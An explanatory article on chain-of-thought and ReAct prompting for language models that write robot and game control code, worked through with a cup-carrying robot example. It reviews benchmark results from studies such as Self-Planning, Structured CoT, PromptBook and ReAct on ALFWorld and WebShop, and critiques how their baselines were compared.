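# Chain-of-thought and ReAct prompting when language models write control code

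## Control code and the prompts being compared

Chain-of-thought prompting (CoT) and ReAct are two ways of getting a language model to reason in words while it works on a task. Researchers first tried them on tasks such as arithmetic problems and questions about Wikipedia articles. Both now also appear in research on language models that write programs to control robots, game characters and other systems. Researchers in this area often use CoT or ReAct as a baseline, running it on the same tasks as their new method and reporting the difference in results. Each name covers more than one procedure, so the meaning of that difference depends on exactly what they ran.

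A language model extends a starting text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, then adds one. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including text the model has just produced, so reasoning written before the code can change the code. A prompt for controlling a robot usually contains the task and a list of functions the model may call. It often also contains one or more exemplars, which are worked examples of similar tasks.

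Control code is a program that decides what a machine does, usually by calling ready-made functions known as primitives. In *A Comparison of Prompt Engineering Techniques for Task Planning and Execution* (Bode, Pätzold and colleagues, 2024), a simulated household robot has five primitives: drive to a room, find objects there, grasp an object, put it down, and exit when the task is done. Control code can also use loops and conditions. In an example from *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a robot keeps moving until its camera detects an apple.

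Primitives differ greatly in how much of a task they handle. A function that stacks a list of objects in order leaves the model much less to get wrong than one that only computes the joint angles for a given hand position. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on robot manipulation and found that success rates fell as high-level primitives gave way to low-level ones. Any score therefore partly reflects the work of whoever wrote the primitives.

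### One task, four prompts

Suppose a robot must carry every cup in the kitchen to the sink. The prompt does not give the number of cups, so the robot must go and look. This makes the task interactive, meaning that the agent gets some of the information it needs only after it has acted. In this example, there are three cups, and a plate sits on top of the second. The primitives are `drive_to`, `find` (which returns a list of the objects in view), `grasp` (which reports whether it worked) and `place`.

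Direct prompting is a request for the code at once, with no request for reasoning. A typical prompt of this kind, from *Seq@K* (2026), a study of repeated attempts at coding problems, ends with the instruction "Return only the Python code." For the cups, a model might produce this:

```python
drive_to("kitchen")
for cup in find("cup"):
    grasp(cup)
    place(cup, "sink")
```

These four lines are a controller, a complete control program that runs without calling the model for each action. The loop runs once for each cup that `find` returns, so the program works for one cup or twenty without the model being given the count. But the program doesn't handle the plate. When `grasp` fails on the second cup, the program ignores the failure, runs `place` with an empty gripper, and moves on to the third cup, leaving the second on the counter.

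With CoT, the model writes its reasoning before the code. This reasoning is normally ordinary text, but here it appears as code comments.

```python
# Thought: The number of cups is unknown,
#   so loop over whatever the robot finds.
# Thought: A grasp can slip, so repeat it until it works.
drive_to("kitchen")
for cup in find("cup"):
    while not grasp(cup):
        pass
    place(cup, "sink")
```

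The extra loop handles a slipping gripper, but it does harm when there is a plate on the second cup, because the robot keeps trying to grasp that cup and never gets to the third. A programmer who had thought of plates could add a few lines for them, but only before the robot starts. Bode and colleagues note the same limit in an earlier system in which a GPT model wrote robot code. The program could branch when something unexpected happened, but only if it had been written to cover that case.

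In act-only prompting, the model issues one action at a time instead of writing a complete program. After each action, it receives an observation, which is what the environment returns (shown here to the right of the arrow), before issuing the next one.

```
drive_to("kitchen")        -> in the kitchen
find("cup")                -> cup 1, cup 2, cup 3
grasp("cup 1")             -> holding cup 1
place("cup 1", "sink")     -> cup 1 is in the sink
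grasp("cup 2")             -> failed: plate on top
grasp("plate")             -> holding the plate
place("plate", "counter")  -> plate is on the counter
grasp("cup 2")             -> holding cup 2
...
```

With ReAct, nobody had to anticipate the plate, but the method calls the model for every action. It has made eleven calls by the time the third cup is in the sink, whereas direct prompting needed only one.

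Stepwise ReAct is the same procedure with written reasoning between the actions:

```
# Thought: The number of cups is unknown, so look first.
drive_to("kitchen")        -> in the kitchen
find("cup")                -> cup 1, cup 2, cup 3
# Thought: Three cups. Take them in order.
grasp("cup 1")             -> holding cup 1
place("cup 1", "sink")     -> cup 1 is in the sink
grasp("cup 2")             -> failed: plate on top
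# Thought: The plate must come off first.
#   After that, cups 2 and 3 remain.
grasp("plate")             -> holding the plate
...
```

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *ReAct*. At each step, the model picks an item from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions the environment accepts and L is the set of all possible texts. After an action, the environment returns an observation. An item from L is a thought, which does not affect the environment and is only added to the context, the record of everything so far on which the next choice depends. The researchers had the model write a thought before every action in question answering, but let it choose when to write one in long household tasks, where thoughts were sparse.

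The cup transcripts show the form of each method, not how well it works. A model under act-only prompting might remove the plate, as above, or repeat the failed grasp ten times. Experiments are needed to test whether writing out thoughts makes the sensible action more likely, and ReAct did better in the first experiments, by Yao and colleagues.

### Where the thoughts stand and when the observations return

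These names reflect two separate choices, where the thoughts appear and when observations get back to the model rather than just to the program. The four-line controller above, for example, receives the list of cups, but the model that wrote it does not.

| Thoughts | Observations never return | Observations return after each full run | Observations return after each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct prompting | Write-run-revise loop, code only | Act-only prompting |
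| All at the start | CoT, one program | Plan, then a program that the model revises | Plan, then observed actions |
| Between steps | (no steps to reason between) | Write-run-revise loop, reasoning before each rewrite | Stepwise ReAct |

In a write-run-revise loop, the model writes a program, receives feedback from running it, and rewrites it. After the first run in the kitchen, the feedback would include the fact that the second grasp had failed because of a plate, and the model could add the missing lines. The loop does not require any written thoughts. In *Seq@K*, the model receives all its earlier attempts with feedback on each, sometimes only that the last program failed, and the prompt still calls for only code.

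Researchers also differ on where the second run begins. Fu and colleagues never reset the environment during a trial, so a second program would start with two cups already in the sink. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a model write controllers for Atari games. They ran each controller for a whole episode, gave the model the record and the score, and tried the revised controller in a new episode. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes the same procedure for a robot arm. Starting again takes no effort in a video game, but in a real kitchen somebody has to put the cups back.

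Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. A request for code alone, as in the top row of the table, may therefore still produce reasoning first.

### Two meanings of CoT, two meanings of ReAct

In work on programming, "CoT" usually means some reasoning followed by one program, with no observations. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses the term that way. In the robot study by Bode and colleagues, the model first writes a plan, then calls primitives one at a time, receives the result of each call, and plans again after every 15 calls. That kind of CoT can cope with the plate, unlike a single program written without plates in mind. In their plain baseline, the model also sees the result of each call, so the baseline is act-only prompting,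 not direct prompting. Comparing CoT with this baseline therefore measures what a plan adds for a model that already gets feedback, and the result may not hold for a model that gets none.

The meaning of "ReAct" varies just as much. For Ahmed and colleagues, it means one model call for each action in the game. In *SAFEdit*, a study of how well models edit existing code on instruction, Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues (2026) use it for a single agent that edits the code, runs the tests, reasons about the result and edits again. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) includes the text of a prompt of this second kind. The model writes a thought, submits a complete program to a tool called `run_tests`, reads the observation, and then gives a final answer. One version of the prompt requires the model to run the tests. The other lets it answer directly, and when it does, it has received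 no observation, so the process labelled ReAct is at most CoT.

Both meanings occur in Zhou and colleagues' paper. On programming problems, each action is a whole program, and the observation is the result of tests that a language model wrote. On a shopping website, each action is a single search or click. The programming results also show why the two choices in the table need to be separated. With GPT-3.5, CoT solved 46.9% of the problems in one benchmark and ReAct solved 56.9%, but the CoT runs got no test results, so the methods differed in feedback as well as in where the thoughts were placed. Seeing the failed tests might account for the whole ten-point difference. Adding runs in which the model revised its programs without writing thoughts would have helped to settle this, but the comparison doesn't include any.

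Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting parts of their ReAct prompt to make the baselines. For question answering, they wrote exemplars containing thoughts, actions and observations. They removed the thoughts to make the act-only prompt, the actions and observations to make the CoT prompt, and all three to make the plain prompt. The act-only and ReAct prompts therefore differ only in whether they include thoughts.

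Other teams keep the model and test setup the same instead. Tarshish and colleagues ran their own system and ReAct on GPT-4.1, with the same test runner and the same limit of three iterations, and their system scored 8.6 percentage points higher. They also report a lead of 3.8 points over the best single-prompt result, but that result came from the benchmark's published scores and used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, so this comparison is much weaker evidence about the method. Sometimes an equal limit on model calls doesn't work. Ahmed and colleagues' method needed at most 20 calls per run, one per episode, whereas ReAct would have used 20 calls on its first 20 actions, so they limited ReAct by the number of tokens instead.

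### Benchmarks and scores

Four benchmarks come up again and again in this literature:

- HumanEval, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with tests.
- MBPP, from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, has 974 short Python problems for entry-level programmers, with three tests each.
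- ALFWorld, from Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, is a household in text form, where an agent must search for an object and then, for example, wash it and put it away.
- WebShop, from Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where an agent searches and clicks until it buys something to match a written request.

None of these four benchmarks quite tests control code, so their results apply to robots only by analogy. In HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes programs, but they do not control anything in an environment. ALFWorld and WebShop have interactive environments, but the agent normally issues single commands instead of writing a program.

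The usual score for programming problems is pass@1, the share of problems that the first generated program solves. Chen and colleagues estimate it from many samples. They generate n programs for a problem (200 in their case), count the number c that pass every test, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n.

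Some researchers don't limit pass@1 to the first program a model writes. Zhou and colleagues' search method generates five programs in each of up to eight rounds and selects the one that does best on model-written tests. They then report how often that program passes the real tests as pass@1. Fu and colleagues use the term for robot trials in which the model may write several programs in succession. This looser usage can make a method look considerably better. For example, Tarshish and colleagues' system solved 51.2% of its tasks at the first attempt and 68.6% after revisions.

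For interactive tasks, the usual measure is the success rate, the share of runs that reach the goal. It gives no credit for partial completion, so a robot that takes two of three cups to the sink does no better than one that takes none. WebShop also reports an average score, based on how many of the requested features, options and price limits the purchase meets. If a request names two features, one option and a maximum price, the right kind of product with one feature missing scores 75 out of 100 but still counts as a failure. The best agent in the original WebShop study averaged 62.4 out of 100 and succeeded 28.7% of the time.

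## The case for reasoning in words before writing code

Programmers usually work out what a hard program has to do before they write it, splitting the job into parts and deciding on their order. Researchers who favour CoT for code expect the same approach to help a language model. Under direct prompting, the first line of code fixes much of the program's structure before the model has written anything about the task as a whole.

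### From arithmetic to robot plans

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced CoT in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Until then, an exemplar normally paired a question with its answer. They inserted a worked solution between the two and left the model unchanged. In one of their questions, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After exemplars with bare answers, the model answered 27. After exemplars with worked solutions, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

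A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so a direct answer leaves it little room to work through several steps. In an arithmetic problem, for example, once the model has written an intermediate result of 3, it can use that number when producing the next token and has only one addition left to do. A plan for a program could help in the same way. If the model has already written "repeat this for each cup", it no longer has to work out the need for a loop while also getting the code right.

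On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, a prompt with eight worked examples raised the score of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and most models with fewer than 10 billion did worse when they reasoned first. Even large models showed little or no gain on problems that took a single step.

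Wei and colleagues also tested CoT on SayCan, a task closer to control code, in which the model turns a request into a sequence of robot actions from a fixed list. In one exemplar, a user asks for something that isn't a fruit. The reasoning is to bring an energy bar, and the plan is to find it, pick it up, find the user and put it down. CoT raised PaLM's score from 80.8% to 91.7%, or about 13 more correct plans out of 120. OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on code, gained only 2.5 points. The plans contain no loops or conditions, so they are simpler than most controllers.

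Chain-of-thought prompting can improve accuracy even without worked solutions. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the exemplars with the sentence "Let's think step by step". This method is called zero-shot CoT because the prompt has no exemplars. The first request produces the reasoning, and the second repeats that reasoning and asks for the final answer. With a GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Accuracy was higher with eight worked exemplars, at 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. The added sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

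### Self-Planning

Neither of those studies asked a model to write programs. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023) applied CoT to code in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*. They argued that it made the task little easier, because reasoning that spells out every operation is almost the program itself in English, and about as hard to get right. Their method, Self-Planning, has the model write a short numbered list of subtasks instead. Each step starts with a verb and leaves out the details, so a step can be "Check if a number is prime" but shouldn't explain how to check. Steps may include conditions and loops.

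The first prompt contains up to eight tasks with handwritten plans, followed by the new task. In that format, a prompt for the cups might look like this, with one invented exemplar:

Given the task "Put the tallest book on the shelf into the box," a language model can write a plan in words before it writes code. The plan is to find all the books on the shelf, compare their heights, and put the tallest one into the box.

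Task: Carry every cup in the kitchen to the sink.
Plan:
```

The model continues the text with a plan for the cups. A second prompt then gives it the task and the plan together, and it writes the code. One real task was to find the n-th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number. When prompted directly, Codex wrote code that calculated Fibonacci numbers but never tested whether they were prime. With a four-step plan, it wrote and called a separate function to test for primes.

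Jiang and colleagues ran Codex on HumanEval, and again on a version with more than 100 extra tests per problem:

| Prompt | Pass@1, original tests | Pass@1, extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, no exemplars | 48.1% | 37.2% |
| Direct, exemplars with code | 52.6% | 44.2% |
| CoT, exemplars with detailed steps and code | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Self-Planning | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| Plan derived from the correct program | 74.4% | 57.7% |

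The reported 25.4% improvement over direct prompting is relative, and the absolute gain is 12.2 percentage points. Some of that gain comes from the exemplars, since the direct prompt in the first row has none. The gain over prompting with code exemplars is 7.7 points.

The extra, stricter tests weaken the result further. Eight of the 164 problems served as exemplars, which left 156. Of these, Self-Planning solved ten more than CoT on the original tests, but only one more on the stricter tests. On the stricter tests it also solved 14 more than direct prompting without exemplars, but exemplars with code already accounted for 11 of those.

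The results by difficulty are more consistent with the case for planning. The researchers had GPT-4 rate each problem's difficulty and then reviewed the ratings. Self-Planning scored 6 points higher than direct prompting without exemplars on the easiest problems and 19 points higher on the hardest, where there is more to plan. The researchers also tried zero-shot CoT, which reached 50.6% when the model wrote the code in response to a second request, but only 18.0% when it had to produce the reasoning and code in one response.

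### Structured CoT

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, also found that ordinary CoT did little for code, adding only 0.82 points to ChatGPT's HumanEval score compared with exemplars containing code. They blamed the form of the reasoning, a flat list of English steps in which "Iterate through the list" does not make clear which of the later steps belong inside the loop. Any program can be built from sequences, branches (if this, do that) and loops, so they had the model reason in those three structures, starting with the program's inputs and outputs.

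Their first prompt gives three exemplars and asks the model to "write a rough solving process". Here is a shortened version for the cups, without the exemplars, followed by an invented response:

```
Task: Carry every cup in the kitchen to the sink.
Outline a solution using sequences, branches and loops.
Begin with the input and output.
```

Input: room: string
Output: moved: list of cups
1: drive to the room
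2: for each cup in view do
3:     if the grasp works then
4:         place the cup in the sink and add it to moved
5:     else
6:         clear whatever is on top and try again
7: return moved
```

To write the branch on line 3, the model has to decide what happens when a grasp fails, a case that the directly prompted controller for this task did not handle. The format doesn't require that branch, though, so the model may omit it. The second prompt contains the outline, a warning that it may contain errors, and a request for the code. A person can also correct the outline between the two steps.

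On HumanEval, ChatGPT scored 53.3% with ordinary CoT and 60.6% with Structured CoT, while Codex rose from 43.8% to 49.8%. ChatGPT gained about five points on MBPP. When ChatGPT had five attempts at each HumanEval problem, its gain from Structured CoT shrank to 1.8 points.

The comparison has a flaw that favours Structured CoT. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 for all the baselines' output, but for Structured CoT they used 0.8 for the outline and zero for the code. That difference could matter a good deal. Jiang and colleagues tested the same version of Codex with a direct prompt at temperature zero and got 48.1%, whereas Li and colleagues got 40.2% at 0.8. The two teams' set-ups differed in other ways, but the gap is about as large as the gain credited to either method.

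Li and colleagues tested versions with parts of the method removed, which give a fairer estimate, assuming these kept the same temperatures. ChatGPT scored 55.7% without the three structures but with the input and output lines, so the structures added about five points. Removing the input and output lines instead lowered the score by only one point.

Both teams also found that more detailed reasoning could lower scores. Replacing the outline with pseudocode, which is closer to a real program, lowered ChatGPT's score from 60.6% to 55.2%. When Jiang and colleagues had Codex expand its plan into detailed steps before coding, its score fell from 60.3% to 56.4%. The most useful reasoning in these tests covered the main parts of the program and left the details for the coding step.

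Researchers have continued to develop both ideas. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists several later methods, including one that has the model divide a problem into modules. *BODHI* (2026), a method for writing specifications of operating-system code, draws on Structured CoT but applies the structure to the reference material in the prompt. Independent comparisons of the original methods have produced more mixed results than the tests in the papers that introduced them.

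### Added computation and added evidence

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, describe these methods with one formula:

P(Y|X) ≈ P(C|X) · P(Y|X,C)

X is the task description, C is the chain of reasoning and Y is the program. P(Y|X) is the probability of the program given the task, P(C|X) is the probability of the chain given the task, and P(Y|X,C) is the probability of the program given both the task and the chain. The exact value of P(Y|X) is the sum of P(C|X) × P(Y|X,C) over every chain the model might write.

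Suppose a model writes a good plan 60% of the time and a poor one otherwise, and that it then writes correct code 90% of the time after a good plan and 20% of the time after a poor one. Its overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Planning helps only if direct prompting succeeds less often than that, and the success rate of direct prompting has to be measured separately.

To express how much a chain helps, Jin and colleagues use a measure called conditional mutual information:

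I(Y;C|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the program for someone who knows only the task, and H(Y|X,C) is what remains once they have also read the chain. The difference, I(Y;C|X), is the information the chain adds. If four programs are equally likely given the task, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A chain that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it adds 1 bit of information. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues use pass@1 and the number of tokens as indirect signs of this quantity, which they do not calculate.

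The measure does not distinguish good plans from bad ones when a model writes its own chain. This is an inference from the definitions, not a finding of Jin and colleagues. Suppose Y is the correct program, as they intend. The model writes the chain using only the task description, its fixed parameters and some random choices, so for that model the chain contains no evidence about the correct program beyond what the task description gave. H(Y|X,C) therefore equals H(Y|X), and the information added is zero, however good the plan. If Y is instead the program that the model goes on to write, the measure can be high, but a bad plan that the model follows closely scores as well as a good one.

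Any benefit from a chain of this kind must therefore come from extra computation. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 might first write down 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. These lines add no information about the product, because the question already determines it, but they make the answer much easier to find. Entropy doesn't measure the effort needed to work out an answer, so it doesn't capture this benefit.

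Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before answering and found that extra tokens alone are not enough. On GSM8K, Google's LaMDA scored 6.4% with dots, 6.5% with a direct answer and 14.3% with CoT. It scored 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. In the robot-planning task, dots lowered PaLM's score from 80.8% to 74.2%. The benefit seems to come from having useful intermediate results in the text before the answer.

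An observation can also add evidence, and the case for ReAct rests largely on observations that do. In the cup task, a model might work out by reasoning that its code should handle blocked cups, but it cannot deduce from the instruction that a plate is sitting on the second cup. If a blocked cup and a clear one were equally likely beforehand, seeing the plate supplies one bit of information. Some observations supply none, such as a report that a grasp worked when grasps never fail.

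A plan from an outside source can also add new information. Jiang and colleagues produced the plans in the last row of their table from the correct programs, so those plans contained information about the answer. They treat the resulting 74.4% as a rough upper limit for planning, but part of the 14-point lead over Self-Planning may come from that information rather than from better planning. In another test, a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% under direct prompting, 30.1% with its own plans, and 44.9% with plans from the larger Codex model.

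The same issue applies to the experiments by Jin and colleagues, who had GPT-5-Mini write the Self-Planning and Structured CoT chains for all six models they tested. A gain from these chains may reflect help from another model as well as the benefit of reasoning first.

### PromptBook

*How to Prompt Your Robot*, a 2023 workshop paper by Arenas, Xiao and colleagues, presents PromptBook, a recipe for prompting language models to write robot code. A PromptBook prompt combines examples with a description of the robot, documentation for its primitives (the API), and its physical limits, such as which bin each arm can reach. It also includes chain-of-thought reasoning, written as comments in the examples' code. In one example, the comments compare the positions of two bottles to find the one on the right, then work through the possible grasps, ending with the choice of one from above.

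The main comparison tested instructions and exemplars, not CoT. On sorting tasks for a two-armed robot, Google's PaLM 2-L had a planning success rate of 71% with instructions alone, 72% with exemplars alone and 93% with both. The team also had GPT-4 write new movements for a real robot, using a prompt with CoT comments. The robot picked up objects in 83% of trials and opened drawers in 50% or 71%, depending on the drawer. The team reported no run without the comments, so these results do not show what CoT added.

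The nearest test used a related kind of comment, which described the state expected after each action. A mobile robot had to sort rubbish between three bins, and it could use a bin only when standing in front of it. In some prompts, the comments in the exemplars gave the robot's position, what it was holding and what each bin contained, and GPT-4 then wrote similar comments in its own code. The comments raised its success rate from 8% to 17% when the prompt had only exemplars, and from 30% to 74% when it also had instructions. Without them, the model often lost track of the robot's position.

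GPT-4 predicted each state in these comments from the starting position and the actions it had already written, so its comments added computation but no new evidence about the bins. They may not explain the whole gain, because the comments in the exemplars also showed the model what each primitive does. The method also doesn't check predictions against the real bins. In one published exemplar, a bottle appears in the landfill bin for a single step, although no action put it there.

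## The case for alternating reasoning with action

If a bottle slips out of the gripper, PromptBook's next comment is still written as if the robot were holding it. Yao and colleagues designed ReAct for situations like this. They argue that a model should alternate between reasoning and acting, because reasoning helps it choose actions and actions bring in facts to reason about.

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with someone cooking. Between two steps, a cook might notice that everything is cut and put water on to boil, or find that there is no salt and use soy sauce instead. In both cases a thought decides the next action. A cook might also open the fridge to see what dinner could be, acting to get information to reason with. In a blog post about the method, Yao and colleagues call the first pattern "reason to act" and the second "act to reason".

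Earlier methods mostly provided either written reasoning or information from the environment. With CoT alone, a model cannot look anything up, so an invented fact early in the reasoning can make every later step wrong. Earlier systems that used language models to choose robot actions could take in facts from the environment, but they did little written reasoning about the goal or progress towards it. ReAct gives the model both extra computation, through its written thoughts, and evidence, through its observations.

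### Thoughts as an extra kind of action

At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ from A, the actions the environment accepts. The choice depends on the context so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The policy, π(aₜ|cₜ), gives the probability of each action aₜ in the context cₜ. When the agent is a prompted language model, this is the probability that the model writes a particular command as the next line of the transcript.

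Under act-only prompting, the model has to choose the right command directly from the context, without writing out any reasoning first. Suppose the task is to put a clean knife on a countertop, and the robot has just picked up a knife. The context contains all the information needed for the next command, but the goal is near the top, the sink is one item in a long list of furniture, and the knife appears in the last line.

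ReAct enlarges A to Â = A ∪ L by adding L, all possible texts. The context then grows in one of two ways:

- After an action, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁).
- After a thought, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

A thought âₜ brings no new observation and can only affect later choices, since the model then picks its next action from π(a|cₜ, âₜ) instead of π(a|cₜ). If the thought is that the robot has the knife and should go to the sink, the right command almost repeats the thought.

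L, the set of possible texts, is unlimited, so an agent learning from scratch would have far too many to try. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by using a model that already writes fluent English. They leave its parameters unchanged and show it a few transcripts in which a person has added thoughts to the actions.

The method needs very little code. In the GPT-3 version released in *ReAct Prompting* (Yao, 2023), a short loop asks the model for one line at a time. If the line starts with "think:", the reply is always "OK."; otherwise, the reply is the game's response. The loop then adds the model's line and the reply to the context. It ends after 49 turns, including thoughts, so a model that wrote a thought before every action would have only 24 actions.

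*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) analyses the delay that thinking causes, using a similar formal model in which thoughts earn no reward of their own. Reinforcement learning usually applies a discount, γ, which makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. If a thought takes as much time as an action, it delays the reward, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the actions that follow. If a thought takes 1/k as long as an action, a discount of γ^(1/k) per thought accounts for the shorter delay.

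### One ALFWorld game

Yao and colleagues published three attempts at the same ALFWorld game, in which the agent must put a clean knife on a countertop. The ReAct attempt succeeded with five thoughts and 16 actions:

| Thought, shortened | What the thought does | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Find and take a knife, clean it in the sink, put it on a countertop | Divides the goal into ordered steps | The model wrote another thought |
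| List the likely places for a knife and check them, starting with cabinet 1 | Uses everyday knowledge to plan the search | The agent visited 11 places and saw a knife on countertop 2 |
| Knife found, so take it | Ends the search | It took the knife |
| Knife taken, so go to the sink and clean it | Brings back the cleaning step | It went to the sink and cleaned the knife |
| Knife cleaned, so put it on countertop 1 | Moves to the last step | It went to the countertop and put the knife down |

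The thoughts did not make the search efficient. The list of likely places included every place except the coffee machine and the microwave. The agent also went to three closed cabinets and three closed drawers without opening any of them, so it would have missed a knife in a drawer.

In the act-only attempt, the model found the knife sooner, on its second move. It then carried the knife to another countertop and tried to clean it there, although the sink was elsewhere in the room. The game returned "Nothing happens." The model then repeated a cycle of six commands and never went to the sink. At the same point in the ReAct attempt, the model named the sink in its fourth thought.

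The game's reply does not indicate what went wrong. Shridhar and colleagues had already pointed out that this tends to make an agent with no randomness in its choices repeat a failed command, and they had their own agent try alternatives after a failure. PaLM had no such mechanism in these runs and always chose the most likely next token.

### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

Yao and colleagues ran their main experiments in 2022 with PaLM-540B, on ALFWorld, WebShop and two sets of factual questions. None of these tasks required writing a program, so applying the results to control code is an inference. The inference is most plausible for stepwise ReAct with high-level primitives, because an ALFWorld command such as "open fridge 1" is much like a call to a high-level primitive. It is weaker for write-run-revise loops.

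ALFWorld has six types of task, and the test used 134 games set in rooms that do not appear in the training games. For each type, the researchers added thoughts to three solved training games. Each prompt contained two of the three as examples, which gives six prompts per type when both orders of each pair are counted.

| Thoughts in the exemplars | Best of six prompts | Average of six prompts |
|---|---|---|
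| None (act-only) | 45% | roughly 35% |
| Current goal and subgoal only | 53% | 48% |
| Free choice of thoughts (ReAct) | 71% | 57% |

The act-only average is an estimate based on ReAct's reported average relative gain of 62% over the six trials. The gain ranged from 33% to 90%, so ReAct did better with every pair of exemplars. Even its worst prompt, with a 48% success rate, did better than the best act-only prompt.

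A small improvement in each choice can produce a gap this large. Suppose a game takes 16 actions and a single mistake loses it. An agent that gets each action right 95% of the time would finish 44% of games, and one that gets each right 98% of the time would finish 72%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but the same effect might make thoughts matter more in long tasks.

The scores by task type fit the idea that thoughts help a model keep its place in a sequence. These are the best scores from the six prompts for each type:

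| Task type | Games | Act-only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 24 | 88% | 92% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 18 | 72% | 78% |
| Clean an object, then put it somewhere | 31 | 42% | 58% |
| Heat an object, then put it somewhere | 23 | 74% | 96% |
| Cool an object, then put it somewhere | 21 | 67% | 86% |
| Put two objects somewhere | 17 | 41% | 41% |

ReAct solved 16 more games than act-only prompting, and 14 of those were cleaning, heating or cooling tasks. These tasks have a step between finding the object and putting it down, and the act-only attempt with the knife failed at that step. But ReAct gained nothing on tasks with two objects, which also require the agent to keep track of its progress. With so few games of each type, the pattern is only suggestive.

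These scores also show how much the choice of prompt matters. Weighted by the number of games, they average about 75% for ReAct and 63% for act-only prompting. Picking the best prompt for each type therefore cuts ReAct's lead from 26 points to 12, mostly because act-only prompting improves so much. Both averages are somewhat too high, since the prompts were chosen using the test games. Changing the exemplars also moved ReAct's score by 23 points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) and *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri et al., 2025) attribute ReAct's success mainly to exemplars that closely resemble the test tasks.

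The published example of an act-only prompt still contains one thought, a reminder to put the cleaned lettuce on the dining table. If the researchers ran the prompt as printed, the act-only baseline for cleaning tasks included a little reasoning.

Yao and colleagues also compared ReAct with BUTLER, an agent that Shridhar and colleagues had trained on expert demonstrations, which they reported scored 37%. That score appears to come from a version trained on all six task types together, while ReAct had separate exemplars for each type. Shridhar and colleagues also trained agents on one type at a time. The best of these average about 68% when weighted by the number of games, close to ReAct's 71%. ReAct needed far less data, though, with only two exemplars in each prompt.

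On WebShop, the researchers used 500 shopping requests and one exemplar:

| Method | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Act-only prompting | 62.3 | 30.1% |
| ReAct | 66.6 | 40.0% |
| Agent trained on human demonstrations | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| The same, with added reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

Adding thoughts raised the success rate by 9.9 points but the average score by only 4.3. Many of the act-only purchases may have been nearly right, and thoughts may have helped the model meet the last requirement. In the paper's example, the act-only agent made a much worse mistake. Asked for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips costing less than $50, it clicked on the first result, a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps for $85, and bought it. With ReAct, the model compared three results in a thought, chose one that came in apple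 cinnamon, and bought the sixteen-pack.

However, the model's last thought before that purchase was wrong. The model identified a pack of six as the right option, then clicked on the pack of 16. A thought makes some actions more likely but doesn't guarantee them, so a correct action doesn't prove that the reasoning before it was correct.

Editing only the model's thoughts can still change whether it completes a task. In one ALFWorld game that ReAct had failed, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the model then completed the task. This was only one game, and the hints contained human help. Yao and colleagues suggest that a person could correct an agent this way instead of typing dozens of actions.

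### The comparison with Inner Monologue

Before ReAct, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) returned observations to a language model while a robot worked. It kept adding feedback to the prompt of the model that chose the robot's next skill. The feedback could include which objects were in view, whether the last skill had worked, which parts of the goal the robot had achieved, or a person's answer to a question.

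In one simulated task, a robot arm had to put blocks into bowls of the same colour while Huang and colleagues added random errors to its vision and movements. The success rate was 56% when the language model received only a list of objects, 70% when it also received reports of whether each action had worked, and 82% when it received the list and a description of progress instead of those reports. The researchers sometimes added CoT to the version with progress descriptions, so feedback may not account for all of the last gain.

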